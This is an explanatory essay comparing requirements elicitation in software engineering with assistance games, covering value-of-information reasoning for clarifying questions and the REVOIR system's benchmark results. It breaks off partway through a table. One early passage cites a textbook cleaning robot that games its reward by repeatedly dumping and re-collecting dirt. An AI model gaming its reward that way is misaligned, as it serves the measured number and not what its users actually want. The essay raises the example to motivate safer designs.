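# What software requirements elicitation teaches about AI systems that ask about goals

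## Analysts and AI agents that must find out what people want

Requirements elicitation is the work of finding out what a software system should do before anyone builds it. An analyst discovers and writes down the requirements by talking to the people the system is for, watching them work, reading their documents and showing them drafts. A requirement is something the system must do, or a quality it must have, to serve those people. In banking software, one requirement is that no account balance falls below zero, and another is a limit on how long pages take to load.

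An AI agent, a system that acts on a person's behalf, often starts from a similar position. A request to plan a trip or tidy a spreadsheet may leave out much of what the person cares about, and the agent can either guess or ask. AI researchers model this situation as an assistance game. Software analysts encountered the problem earlier, through their work, and researchers have since studied the mistakes analysts make when they ask questions.

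### How analysts find requirements

A stakeholder is anyone who uses, pays for or is affected by a system. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* (2024), the IEEE Computer Society's reference work on software engineering, lists many, including paying clients, everyday users, regulators, support staff and people who stand to lose if the project succeeds.

Analysts do more than ask these people questions. *Requirements Elicitation*, Zowghi and Coulin's survey of the field's techniques, describes an analyst who runs group sessions, mediates when stakeholders disagree, and writes documents on which a contract may be based. The analyst often also has to speak for programmers and testers who have not yet joined the project.

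In practice, companies sometimes consult a much narrower range of people than the textbooks advise. For *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), Palomares, Franch and colleagues interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish IT companies and asked each about one finished project. Customers took part directly in 15 of the projects, and real end users in only two. In five projects, the company consulted nobody from outside.

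Analysts can choose from many techniques but mostly use a handful. In an interview, the analyst questions one stakeholder at a time, using a fixed list of questions, no list, or a mixture of the two. A questionnaire quickly puts the same written questions to many people, but the analyst can't follow up on an interesting answer and respondents can't ask what a question means. Observation means watching people do their present work. It can reveal habits they would never think to mention, though people may work differently when they know someone is watching. In sorting and ranking exercises, stakeholders group cards that name things in their work, or rank possible features by importance, and explain their choices. A workshop brings several stakeholders together to develop requirements and work through their disagreements. With a prototype, the analyst shows people a rough version of the system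 to get their reactions, but they may grow attached to it and resist anything else.

Of the 24 Swedish practitioners, 20 used meetings, workshops or other group techniques, ten used interviews, and seven worked from existing documents. None mentioned questionnaires. Analysts do not always choose a technique to suit the problem. Zowghi and Coulin cite research in which analysts picked a technique because it was the only one they knew, their favourite, or the one their company's method prescribed.

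Analysts say "elicit" rather than "gather" because they do not believe that requirements are lying around waiting to be collected. The textbook chapter *Requirements Elicitation* describes requirements as "not like fallen fruit". In *Requirements Engineering* (2000), Nuseibeh and Easterbrook reject "capture" for the same reason, since it suggests that asking the right questions is enough.

Finding out what people want is difficult partly because of tacit knowledge, which is what a person knows or wants but does not, or cannot, put into words. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook point out that experts often cannot get at this knowledge by introspection, so what they tell an analyst may not match what they do. Zowghi and Coulin hold that requirements partly emerge during elicitation, and that the process can itself change what stakeholders want as they come to understand the problem and the possible solutions.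 If so, the analyst does more than record what people already want. The terminology does not always reflect this. The *SWEBOK Guide* gives "requirements capture" as another name for elicitation, though it also states that elicitation "is not a passive activity".

### What practitioners find hard

Only two of the 24 people Palomares and colleagues interviewed reported no difficulty with elicitation, and both credited good stakeholders. One described "an educated customer that really knew what she wanted". Ten (42%) said stakeholders had trouble understanding or expressing their needs and priorities, and 12 (50%) said needs changed during the project. Five reported conflicts between stakeholders, and five had trouble reaching a shared view of the project.

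The individual cases are more informative than the counts. One company was moving an old system to a new platform, and the new system was supposed to do what the old one did. Nobody knew how the old one worked, and the customer could not say what should change until tests of the new system failed. In another project, stakeholders never mentioned some features they took for granted, so the requirements left them out. On average, the practitioners rated problems of this sort at about 3 on a scale of importance from 1 to 5. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own network, and most of the projects followed the waterfall approach, in which requirements work largely ends before design begins.

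A much larger survey had similar results. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, took 21 problems from the literature and asked 228 companies in 10 countries which ones they met. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), which reviews the results, companies most often named incomplete or hidden requirements, poor communication between the team and the customer, and moving targets, usually called requirements volatility (the rate at which a project adds, drops or alters requirements). In *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017), which covers 74 Brazilian organisations that answered the same family of surveys, 31 (42%) counted incomplete or hidden requirements among their most critical problems, and 12 put them first. The same number,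 31, complained of requirements too abstract to work from.

It is harder to say how much this damages projects. People often cite the Standish Group's 1994 CHAOS report, whose respondents blamed lack of user input and incomplete requirements more than almost anything else. But according to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold found that the report's figure for cost overruns, 189%, was far higher than in other studies of the period, and that the way it chose respondents probably brought in too many troubled projects. Later surveys have better samples, but they too record what practitioners believe went wrong.

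Newer surveys are mostly about practitioners' use of AI. For *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (2026), Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues collected answers between November 2024 and March 2025. More than half of their respondents had already used generative AI for elicitation, and respondents found it most useful for preparation, such as drafting interview questions. In *AI for Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of 55 software practitioners, 36% thought AI could automate significant parts of elicitation under human oversight, and 2% thought it could do the job alone. Both surveys predate the models of 2026.

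*Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a small study still in its first phase, looks at elicitation itself. Researchers working with Daimler Truck had participants think aloud while they used existing methods to specify what a system should explain to its users. The participants found it hard to connect a need for explanation with particular steps in their work. The old complaint that people cannot easily say what they need thus applies to this new kind of requirement too.

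### What an assistance game is

Research on assistance games began with a worry that machines would pursue the wrong goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for every bit of dirt it picks up. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

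Their proposal, the origin of the assistance game, was to leave the goal unspecified in the machine. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, a number that measures how well things go for the person. The reward depends on a hidden goal or preference, called the intent and written θ, which only the person knows. The robot starts with only a set of possible intents and a probability for each. Its actions earn more reward when it has a better idea of θ, so it has a reason to learn θ without being programmed to be curious. The person has a reason to teach the robot for the same reason.

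Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. If they did so here, the robot would infer a strong preference and make ninety more paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person, when fifty of each would have been worth 50. Making one of each instead gives the person 0.04 less at first but leads the robot to make fifty of each. A person who knows that the robot is learning should therefore act differently from one who works alone.

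Older methods did not allow for this. In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot infers someone's goals by watching them act, assuming that they act as well as they can for their own purposes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to allow for the other things people do when one shows another how to make coffee. The teacher explains the steps and points out where the spare beans are, and the learner asks what a button does and tries making a cup, even if it turns out badly.

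A query here is any move the agent makes to reveal intent, whether a question, a choice between options or a draft. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends the assistance game to conversation and subtracts from the shared reward the user's burden of reading questions, writing answers or putting up with a wrong action. The agent also needs a user model, an assumption about how a person with a given intent would answer or act, because without one it can't infer anything about θ from an answer.

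### How far the two settings match

The parts of the two settings pair up as follows.

| Requirements elicitation | Assistance game | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Agent | Has to learn what someone else wants |
| Stakeholder | User | Has the wants, and lives with the result |
| Requirement | Intent | The standard that a good result must meet |
| Interview question | Query | A move made for the sake of the answer |
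| Prototype | Trial action | Something concrete for the person to react to |

These pairings are an inference, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the robot to an employee whose employer must set the right incentives, and do not discuss software analysts. Still, some of the pairs are close. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of AI personal assistants, builds on the observation that users give a short prompt and then refine their requirements as the agent shows them drafts and asks questions. An analyst uses a prototype in more or less the same way.

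Requirements correspond less closely to intent. A requirement is one written statement among many, whereas θ stands for everything about the task that matters to the person. The original assistance game also assumes that θ is fixed and that the person knows it from the start, which would not be true of many stakeholders in the Swedish interviews. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) relaxes this assumption slightly by modeling users who begin with a general direction, which turns into definite intents only when the assistant brings up relevant options. The paper concedes that real users may begin with no direction and form their wants in the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over what those wants become.

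After asking about requirements, an analyst hands over a document, and other people build the system from it. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* warns that each requirement leads to many design decisions, and each of those to many decisions about code, so an early mistake can cause a lot of rework. But the designers and programmers also have a chance to notice the mistake. An agent, by contrast, acts on its own understanding, perhaps seconds after getting an answer. It does have the advantage of being able to leave a question until the next step depends on it, while an analyst who writes a full specification up front has to foresee what the builders will need.

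What researchers measure is a bigger obstacle to applying one field's results to the other. Zowghi and Coulin note that requirements elicitation has no agreed measure of success. Experiments tend to count what the analyst found rather than test the quality of the resulting system. For example, *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (2024) scores analysts by the share of "domain elements" they identify, meaning the things in the customer's field that a full account would include. Its earlier finding is useful: analysts at various levels of experience identify far fewer than all of these elements in a short open-ended interview. But a count gives equal credit to a trivial detail and to a fact on which the whole design depends.

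AI researchers distinguish between information gain, which is how much a questioner expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty, and value of information, which is how much better it expects to act once it has the answer. The count is closer to information gain, so a technique could score well on it but poorly on value of information, the measure that matters to an agent.

Analysts and AI systems also differ in scale. Good interviewers are scarce, and *LLMREI* (2025), a project to automate interviews with language models, notes that this can keep important points of view out of a project. One of the Swedish practitioners explained the absence of end users by saying that the system was for the whole population of Sweden. An AI service could question that many people, or many times more, for very little money, though it would still take up their time. A badly worded question also does more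 harm in a popular assistant, where it skews millions of answers, than in an analyst's interviews, where it misleads a single project.

Many participants in the software experiments were students. Palomares and colleagues describe a study by Hadar and colleagues (2014) of how much prior knowledge of the customer's field helps an interviewer. Its two experiments had 31 and 38 participants, all taking a university course on requirements, and five professionals gave interviews afterwards as a check. Results like these are better evidence of the mistakes inexperienced questioners make than of what a skilled analyst can do.

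Tests of AI agents often replace the person with a simulated user. In *π-Bench*, a language model plays the user and works from a list of hidden intents until the agent has dealt with every one. This user's wants are already written down, an advantage that ten of the 24 Swedish practitioners did not have with their stakeholders.

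## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

A question takes up the person's time, and the answer may not change what the agent does. To decide whether to ask, an agent can compare the reward it expects from acting at once with the reward it expects from acting after an answer. It should ask if the expected gain outweighs the question's burden on the person. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires several numbers that the agent isn't given, and the formal version of the assistance game shows which ones.

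### The assistance game, formally

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these parts:

- a set of states S, each a way the world could be;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state once both have acted;
- a set Θ of possible intents, one of which, θ, is the person's own;
- a reward function R, which turns a state, a pair of actions and an intent into a number;
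- a prior P₀, the probability of each starting state and intent before anyone has acted;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a random draw of the initial state and θ from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's action and receive the shared reward.

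An intent can contain a lot of detail. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which scales the game up to much larger sets of goals (about 10^400 in its test environment), suggests that in a coding task θ could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass. Some software teams write requirements in much the same way.

The robot's belief about θ assigns a probability to each possible intent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and this belief, so it doesn't need to remember earlier events once it has updated the belief. The proof assumes that the person and the robot agree on their strategies before the person learns θ. Real users make no such agreement, so a working agent has to start from a model of the user.

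### What an answer is worth

The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each intent by the user model's probability that a person with that intent would give this answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the user model is wrong about how people answer, the agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a truthful reply.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, take the next step from decision theory of the 1960s. Write b for the agent's belief and U(θ, a) for the reward that action a brings a person with intent θ. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

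V(b) = the maximum, over actions a, of Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a), summed over θ.

An answer y would change the belief from b to b_y. The net value of a question is then

Σ P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b) − c, summed over possible answers y,

where P(y) is the probability of getting answer y and c is the cost of asking. The first term is the expected reward after the answer, and the second is the expected reward of acting now. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a net value above zero.

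Suppose someone tells an agent to "clean up old records". The agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the person meaning "delete them" and 0.2 to "archive them". Wrongly deleting the records would be a disaster because nobody could get them back, while wrongly archiving them would be a nuisance.

| Action | Reward if the person wanted deletion (0.8) | Reward if the person wanted archiving (0.2) | Expected reward |
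|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −40 | 0 |
| Archive | 6 | 10 | 6.8 |

If the agent has to act now, it should archive, for an expected reward of 6.8, even though it estimates that the person is four times as likely to have meant deletion. If it can ask and get a reliable answer, it will receive 10 whichever the person meant. The question is therefore worth 10 − 6.8 = 3.2, before subtracting the penalty for asking.

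People misread questions and answer in a hurry, so suppose that their answers are right only 90% of the time. The person will say "delete" with probability 0.74 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The agent's estimate of the probability that they want deletion then rises to 0.97, and it deletes. The person will say "archive" with probability 0.26. The agent's estimate then falls to 0.31, and it archives. The expected value across both answers is 8.68, so the question is now worth 1.88. Most of the loss comes from the 2% chance that the person wants an archive, says "delete" by mistake and loses the records.

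If asking carries a penalty of 2, the question is worth asking when answers are reliable, but not when they are right only 90% of the time. Below about 76% accuracy, asking has no value even without a penalty, because the agent would archive regardless of the answer.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. Suppose the agent could restore deleted records from a bin, so that a wrong deletion still earned a reward of 5. Its best choice would then be to delete at once, for an expected reward of 9. A reliable answer would add only 1, even though the agent is as unsure about the person's intent as before. Dong and colleagues criticise agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, because the right threshold differs from task to task. The agent should be about 93% sure before it deletes anything in the original example, but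 only 56% sure when it can restore records from the bin.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* proves that, leaving aside the cost of asking, a question never has negative value, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The proof requires that the agent have the same actions available before and after asking, and that the question change only what the agent knows. Under those conditions, the cost of asking is the only reason not to ask.

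*Modelling and Analysing Software Requirements and Architecture Decisions under Uncertainty* (Busari, 2019) presents a tool that estimates the financial value of reducing uncertainty before making a design decision. Busari tried it on models of real systems, including one for detecting card fraud, and left trials inside an organisation to future work. The tool deals mainly with uncertainty about what a design will achieve. It does not help an analyst choose what to ask a stakeholder in an interview, although the same mathematics could apply.

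### Why information gain can mislead

Information gain is the expected reduction in entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit.

Suppose the agent has settled on archiving, and the person has one of two equally likely folder names in mind but would be just as happy with either. Asking about the name yields a full bit of information but is worth nothing, because the answer would not improve the result. Asking "Delete or archive?" yields 0.72 bits and is worth 3.2. If answers to that question were right only 75% of the time, it would still yield about 0.12 bits but would also be worth nothing.

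*Rational Clarification* shows that value of information reduces to information gain when asking carries no penalty and the agent is rewarded for certainty about the intent instead of success at the task. Information gain is appealing because an agent can calculate it without knowing how bad a mistake would be. But it is not always the best way to choose questions, even when the aim is to learn someone's preferences. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) reports that another method beat the standard information-gain method in a synthetic environment, an assistive robotics task and a language task.

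### A first test with language models

To use the formula, an agent needs probabilities for intents and answers. Dong and colleagues get both from a language model. The model assigns a probability to each intent in a list they provide. It then predicts how a person with each intent would answer a question, and estimates the probabilities again as if it had received that answer. To keep the number of possible answers small, they allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

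They tested this on four tasks. In the first, the agent guesses an animal from a set of 100. In the second, it chooses among 15 diseases using real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis carries ten times the reward of a correct animal guess. In the third, it predicts which of three flights a user will prefer after seeing five of their earlier choices. In the fourth, it shops online for someone whose request leaves out details such as size or colour. The rival methods never asked questions, asked a fixed number, let the model decide whether to ask, or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers tuned the fixed number and the threshold to get the best results from those methods.

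The value-of-information agent matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions, without any tuning. It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. On the two guessing tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, its lead over the best rival grew from 0.34 points at a penalty of 0.01 per question to 1.36 at 0.05, but it trailed by 0.90 at 0.10. At 0.20, the best policy was never to ask, which scored 0, while the agent scored −0.96.

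An agent with accurate estimates would have stopped asking questions when each one carried that penalty. This one probably overestimated the value of its questions. The paper suggests this may be because the models' stated probabilities, though fairly accurate for animals, were less so for diseases, where most of the reward was.

### How REVOIR decides

Dong and colleagues supplied the candidate questions and actions in advance. *Rational Clarification* introduced REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) in September 2026, a system that has a language model write them as it goes along. Suppose a user asks, "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" The 1947 film, the 1994 remake and several television versions each have a different actor in the role. REVOIR proceeds as follows.

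1. The model lists up to five readings of the request, each of which would need a different answer.
2. It scores each reading from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. REVOIR rescales the scores into probabilities.
3. The model drafts an answer and scores the draft against each reading. The average of these scores, weighted by probability, is the expected reward of acting now.
4. The model writes five possible questions. For each one it plays a user who meant the 1947 film, then a user who meant the remake, and so on, and writes the reply that each would give. REVOIR updates its probabilities after each imagined reply, drafts a new answer and scores that.
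5. REVOIR subtracts the costs. If the best question comes out ahead of answering now, it asks that question, and after the real reply it starts again from the first step.

The second step replaces Bayes' rule. A language model can calculate the probability of a sentence, but the researchers avoided these probabilities because they are often sensitive to typos and text length. The fourth step simulates only one question and its answer, so it does not account for the value of a question that is useful only in combination with a later one.

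REVOIR penalizes long messages. In the main runs on this kind of task, there was no penalty for messages of up to 100 words from the agent or 50 from the user. Beyond those limits, the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. A short question with a short answer therefore drew no penalty, however many questions had come before it, even though users may lose patience with repeated questions.

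A system can also learn what someone meant by acting on its best guess and letting the user correct it. If REVOIR names the actor from the 1947 film, the user can reply that they meant the remake. When users can make such corrections, REVOIR adds the expected reward from a second attempt, minus a penalty for the correction, to the value of acting now. It estimates the chance of a correction from its own uncertainty, so if its most likely reading has a probability of 0.6, it assumes a 40% chance of being corrected. Guessing first is often quicker for a film question, but it would be a bad choice in the records example, because the correction would arrive after the agent had deleted the records.

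### Results on ambiguous questions

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each paired with its possible meanings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user. It was given the intended meaning and used it to answer the agent's questions. The same model graded each final answer from 0 to 1.

Several of the methods compared with REVOIR used ReAct, a common method in which a model writes down a thought and then chooses an action, here either asking or answering. Another method asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold, and another was REVOIR with information gain in place of value of information. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model tested, when the agent's first answer was final. A "budget" is the number of words the agent and the user can each use per message without penalty.

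| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| ReAct, majority vote of 20 | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Information gain, budget 100/50 | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, budget 400/200 | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| REVOIR, budget 100/50 | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, budget 400/200 | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Shown the right answer, then rewords it | 0 | 0.619 |

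The last row shows the highest score achievable in practice, so clarification could add only about 0.12 points. REVOIR gained between a third and a half of that. The information-gain version kept asking questions long after its answers had stopped improving, as we would expect from the folder example.

REVOIR's advantage over plain ReAct is narrower than the paper's summary suggests. With the small budget, REVOIR was about as correct as ReAct and asked half as many questions, but it processed roughly four times as much text (10,600 tokens per conversation against 2,600). A majority vote over 20 ReAct runs was more accurate than REVOIR at any budget, though it used over three times as many tokens as REVOIR's most expensive setting. Here REVOIR mostly uses extra computation to save the user's time, which is usually a good trade because computation is cheap and users have limited patience.

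With two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR was more correct than every version of ReAct. The information-gain and threshold methods were nearly as correct as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to ask clarifying questions, it did worse than answering directly. They suspect its training rewarded questions that made a reference answer more probable rather than questions that led to better answers.

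REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer. With the small Llama model and the largest budget, it asked 2.6 questions per conversation instead of 5.6, users made 1.3 corrections, and the answers were slightly better. At the smallest budget, its questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but corrections brought the total to 2.2, slightly more than before. The other methods asked more questions when corrections were possible, which makes little sense if a correction can replace a question.

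The researchers also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before each ReAct step, across five settings. Above the second-lowest setting, the model asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers' explanation is that the models use the extra reasoning to improve the answer rather than to check whether they have understood the question. The models in these tests were small or already old in 2026, so the strongest ones may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent that reasons for longer will ask when it should.

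REVOIR's success had one exception. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was allowed more than minimal reasoning, it did better by answering directly than by any method that asked questions. Asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions. Covering every possibility scored well partly because the grader did not penalise length or answers to readings the user had not meant, but many users would also prefer a list of four names to a question. Archiving is a similar option in the records example because it does fairly well whichever intent is true. An agent has less reason to ask when it has an action like that.

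### Results on household tasks

The second test, ADAPT, has an agent cook breakfast in a text-based simulation for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of those preferences that the result satisfies. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B. The REVOIR figures are for its best version with and without example profiles, which list other users' preferences and which it could read beforehand.

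| Method | Seen users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Told every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, against about 44% for the fine-tuned model, and asked about a fifth as many questions, even though it had to ask them all before it started cooking. The other systems could ask questions while cooking.

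The 56% figure is fairer. "Seen" users for the fine-tuned model are those in its training data, but for REVOIR they are people whose true preferences were among the example profiles, so REVOIR already had access to the right answer.

REVOIR's performance also depended on the hypotheses that went into its rule for deciding when to ask. The best version kept a separate probability for each preference, so it could be sure about the milk and unsure about the drinks. Another version used the same rule but compared complete profiles, each combining several preferences. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. Keeping the preferences separate made a difference of about 15 points.

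### How far to trust the simulated users

No real user talked to REVOIR, since both tests relied on simulated users.

The researchers checked the simulated user against human judgment on CondAmbigQA. Annotators from their university read transcripts and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them as the user. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. They accepted 64 of the 71 answers it had accepted but agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so the simulated user seems to have been stricter. When people compared the quality of two answers and preferred one, they agreed with the automatic grader in 41 of 57 comparisons.

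This was a check on when a conversation should end. The annotators did not have to answer the agent's questions, so it is still unclear whether people would answer them the way the simulated user did.

In a second check, the simulated user was inattentive and one time in five gave a reply such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it still gave the most correct answers of any method when its first answer was final. It also performed well when these replies were far more frequent, while ReAct got visibly worse. But such replies are easy to recognise as useless, and a sensible agent will ignore them. The test did not include confident wrong answers, which are more dangerous, as the 2% chance of a mistaken deletion shows.

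### What the calculation assumes

The true intent must be among the agent's hypotheses, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Suppose the person who said "clean up old records" wanted the agent to merge duplicates. An agent that has thought only of deleting and archiving may ask which one they prefer, get a puzzled answer and become more confident in one of two wrong readings. REVOIR helps by proposing new readings after each reply, but on CondAmbigQA it considers only five at a time. The calculation also undervalues a question like "What do you mean by clean up?", whose main use is to bring up something the agent had not thought of. Analysts have the same difficulty with features that stakeholders take for granted and never mention.

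The person must also be able to say what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still learning what they like by trying things. An assistant that accounted for this learning helped them, but one that assumed they already chose nearly as well as they could sometimes left them worse off than having no assistant.

Some people know what they value but cannot rank their options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone forced to choose between options they find incomparable will look irrational to the agent, because they may choose differently the next time. The paper's remedy is to stop assuming that people can always rank two options. An agent following this approach would need to accept "I can't choose" as an answer and have a user model that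 can represent it.

The proof that information never hurts assumes that asking a question does not change the answer. Leading questions violate this assumption.

The intent must also stay fixed, as it does in the original game, though *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows it to change between rounds.

The agent needs an estimate of how much a question will burden the user. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question and describe measuring mental effort as an open research problem. In REVOIR, the user sets the penalty. A tenth question probably annoys people more than the first, and a question during a meeting more than one at the start of the day.

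The agent also needs to know how bad its mistakes would be, and misjudging this can do more damage. Suppose the agent in the records example thinks a wrong deletion earns 0 when it really earns −40. It will value a reliable answer at 2 instead of 3.2. If asking lowers the reward by 2.5, it will delete the records without asking, expecting a reward of 8 when the true expected reward is 0.

Finally, the agent must have only one person to serve. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people who want different things. Impossibility results about voting apply to such a robot, and the people may have a reason to mislead it about their preferences. If the finance team wants to keep the old records and the IT team wants to delete them, an agent that gets an honest answer from either team learns only what that team wants.

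## Choosing the form of the question

An agent that has decided to ask about the old records must also choose how to ask. It could ask "What do you mean by clean up?" or "Delete or archive?", or it could show the person two possible archives and ask which is better. These questions take different amounts of effort to answer and give the agent different information. Software researchers have drawn on experiments, dating back to the 1980s, that compare ways of asking. Many robotics researchers have concentrated on the choice between two options, because a simple formula can be used to improve the estimate of what the person wants after each choice.

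### Which elicitation techniques did best

Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006), in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, reviewed the experiments available at the time. Interviews were among the most effective techniques, preferably structured ones with content prepared in advance. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud (describing one's reasoning while doing a task) tended to do worse. Using diagrams and other intermediate representations during elicitation made no clear difference. Davis and colleagues call their findings preliminary because hardly anyone had repeated the experiments.

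Dieste and Juristo (2011) gave a fuller account in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*. They started from 564 publications and used 26, which described 30 studies that tested 43 techniques and measured the results in 50 different ways. They could not pool the figures in a meta-analysis, so they looked for studies whose results agreed, and arrived at 17 findings about interviews, card sorting, thinking aloud and laddering. In laddering, the analyst builds a hierarchy from the person's answers, for example by asking what kinds of record there are and, if one kind is a contract, what kinds of contract there are.

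Dieste, Lopez and Ramos added more studies in 2008, in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, while the longer review was still awaiting publication. They explain how they matched experiments that used different terms. One experiment compared the length of interviews and laddering sessions, and another compared "free elicitation" with "hierarchical dichotomization". Free elicitation is marketing researchers' term for an interview, and hierarchical dichotomization is laddering with only two branches at each step, so the reviewers treated the two experiments as making the same comparison and checked whether the results agreed. They also replaced technique names with codes to keep their own preferences from influencing the outcome.

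The update has some of the most relevant results. In the scaling exercises it covers, people rate or compare a set of items.

| Comparison | Result | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Laddering and card sorting | Laddering gathers fuller information | 2 in favour, 1 found no difference |
| Unstructured interviews and scaling | Interviews are more efficient | 2 in favour |
| Unstructured interviews and scaling | Scaling is harder to apply | 2 in favour |
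| Unstructured interviews and laddering | Laddering is harder to apply | 2 in favour |
| Laddering and card sorting | No difference in the time needed to transcribe a session | 3 found no difference |

Two or three studies are limited evidence, and the update's discussion contradicts its own results table. The discussion describes scaling as less efficient than laddering, but the table shows them as equally efficient.

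The studies also collected different information from what an agent needs. Both experiments behind the scaling results in the table, one in marketing and one in wood products research, were about "attribute elicitation". They compared ways of finding out which attributes of a product people consider, a task that suits an interview. Much of the other experimental work came from knowledge engineering, which aims to draw out a specialist's knowledge for use in an expert system. A technique that extracts a geologist's knowledge of rocks well may be no better than others at finding out what the geologist wants from a piece of software.

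One of the older experiments used informants with little experience of the subject. It tended to find no difference between techniques where other experiments found one. The form of the question may therefore matter less when the person has little to tell, though a single experiment can't establish that.

The choice of measure matters too. *What do researchers mean by “the right requirements elicitation techniques”?* (Carrizo, Ortiz and Aguirre, 2016) found 58 ways of measuring a technique's quality in 43 publications. Some counted requirements or goals, some counted concepts per unit of time, and others relied on the researchers' opinion of what suited a given problem. As noted earlier, counts like these give trivial details as much weight as important ones.

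### Prepared prompts

Advice to use a structured interview is still vague, because the structure can be almost anything. In *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation*, Browne and Rogich (2001) compared three sets of prompts for asking users about a software application. The first used ordinary question words (who, what, when, where, how and why), and the second came from a theoretical model of how people organise knowledge. Browne and Rogich built the third from their own model of how elicitation works, and it drew out the most requirements.

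All three groups of users got prepared prompts, so the result suggests that the content of a prompt matters, as well as whether users get one. But the best-performing set was the researchers' own, and they judged performance by quantity.

*Semantic Structuring in Analyst Acquisition and Representation of Facts in Requirements Analysis* (Marakas and Elam, 1998) describes a laboratory experiment on the types of question that analysts asked in interviews about a business system. The researchers then checked the accuracy of the diagrams that represented what the analysts had learned, a measure closer to what an agent needs. Certain types of question were associated with more accurate diagrams, regardless of the analyst's experience. Marakas and Elam conclude that analysts do not necessarily learn disciplined questioning through practice, but that training can improve it. If so, imitating transcripts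 of experienced analysts may not be enough for an AI agent, since some of those analysts never learned to ask well.

In *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, Carrizo, Dieste and López examined the weaknesses of five interview experiments, including these two. They report that structured interviews have done better overall than unstructured ones, but that there are too few experiments for a meta-analysis. All five experiments took place in laboratories, and the paper lists 24 limitations across them. Eleven of these concern the participants, such as their motivation, their experience or their playing a role. An employee pretending to need a system can answer prepared questions fluently, because they don't have the half-formed wants that make real interviews difficult.

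Prepared prompts are easy to borrow for an agent because a developer can write a good set once and give it to every copy, while a company has to train its analysts one by one.

### The forms that agents use

Research on learning agents uses four main forms of query. The last column of the table gives the closest elicitation technique to each, but these matches are rough and inferred from how the techniques work.

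| Form | Example with the old records | Closest elicitation technique |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What do you mean by clean up?" | Open interview |
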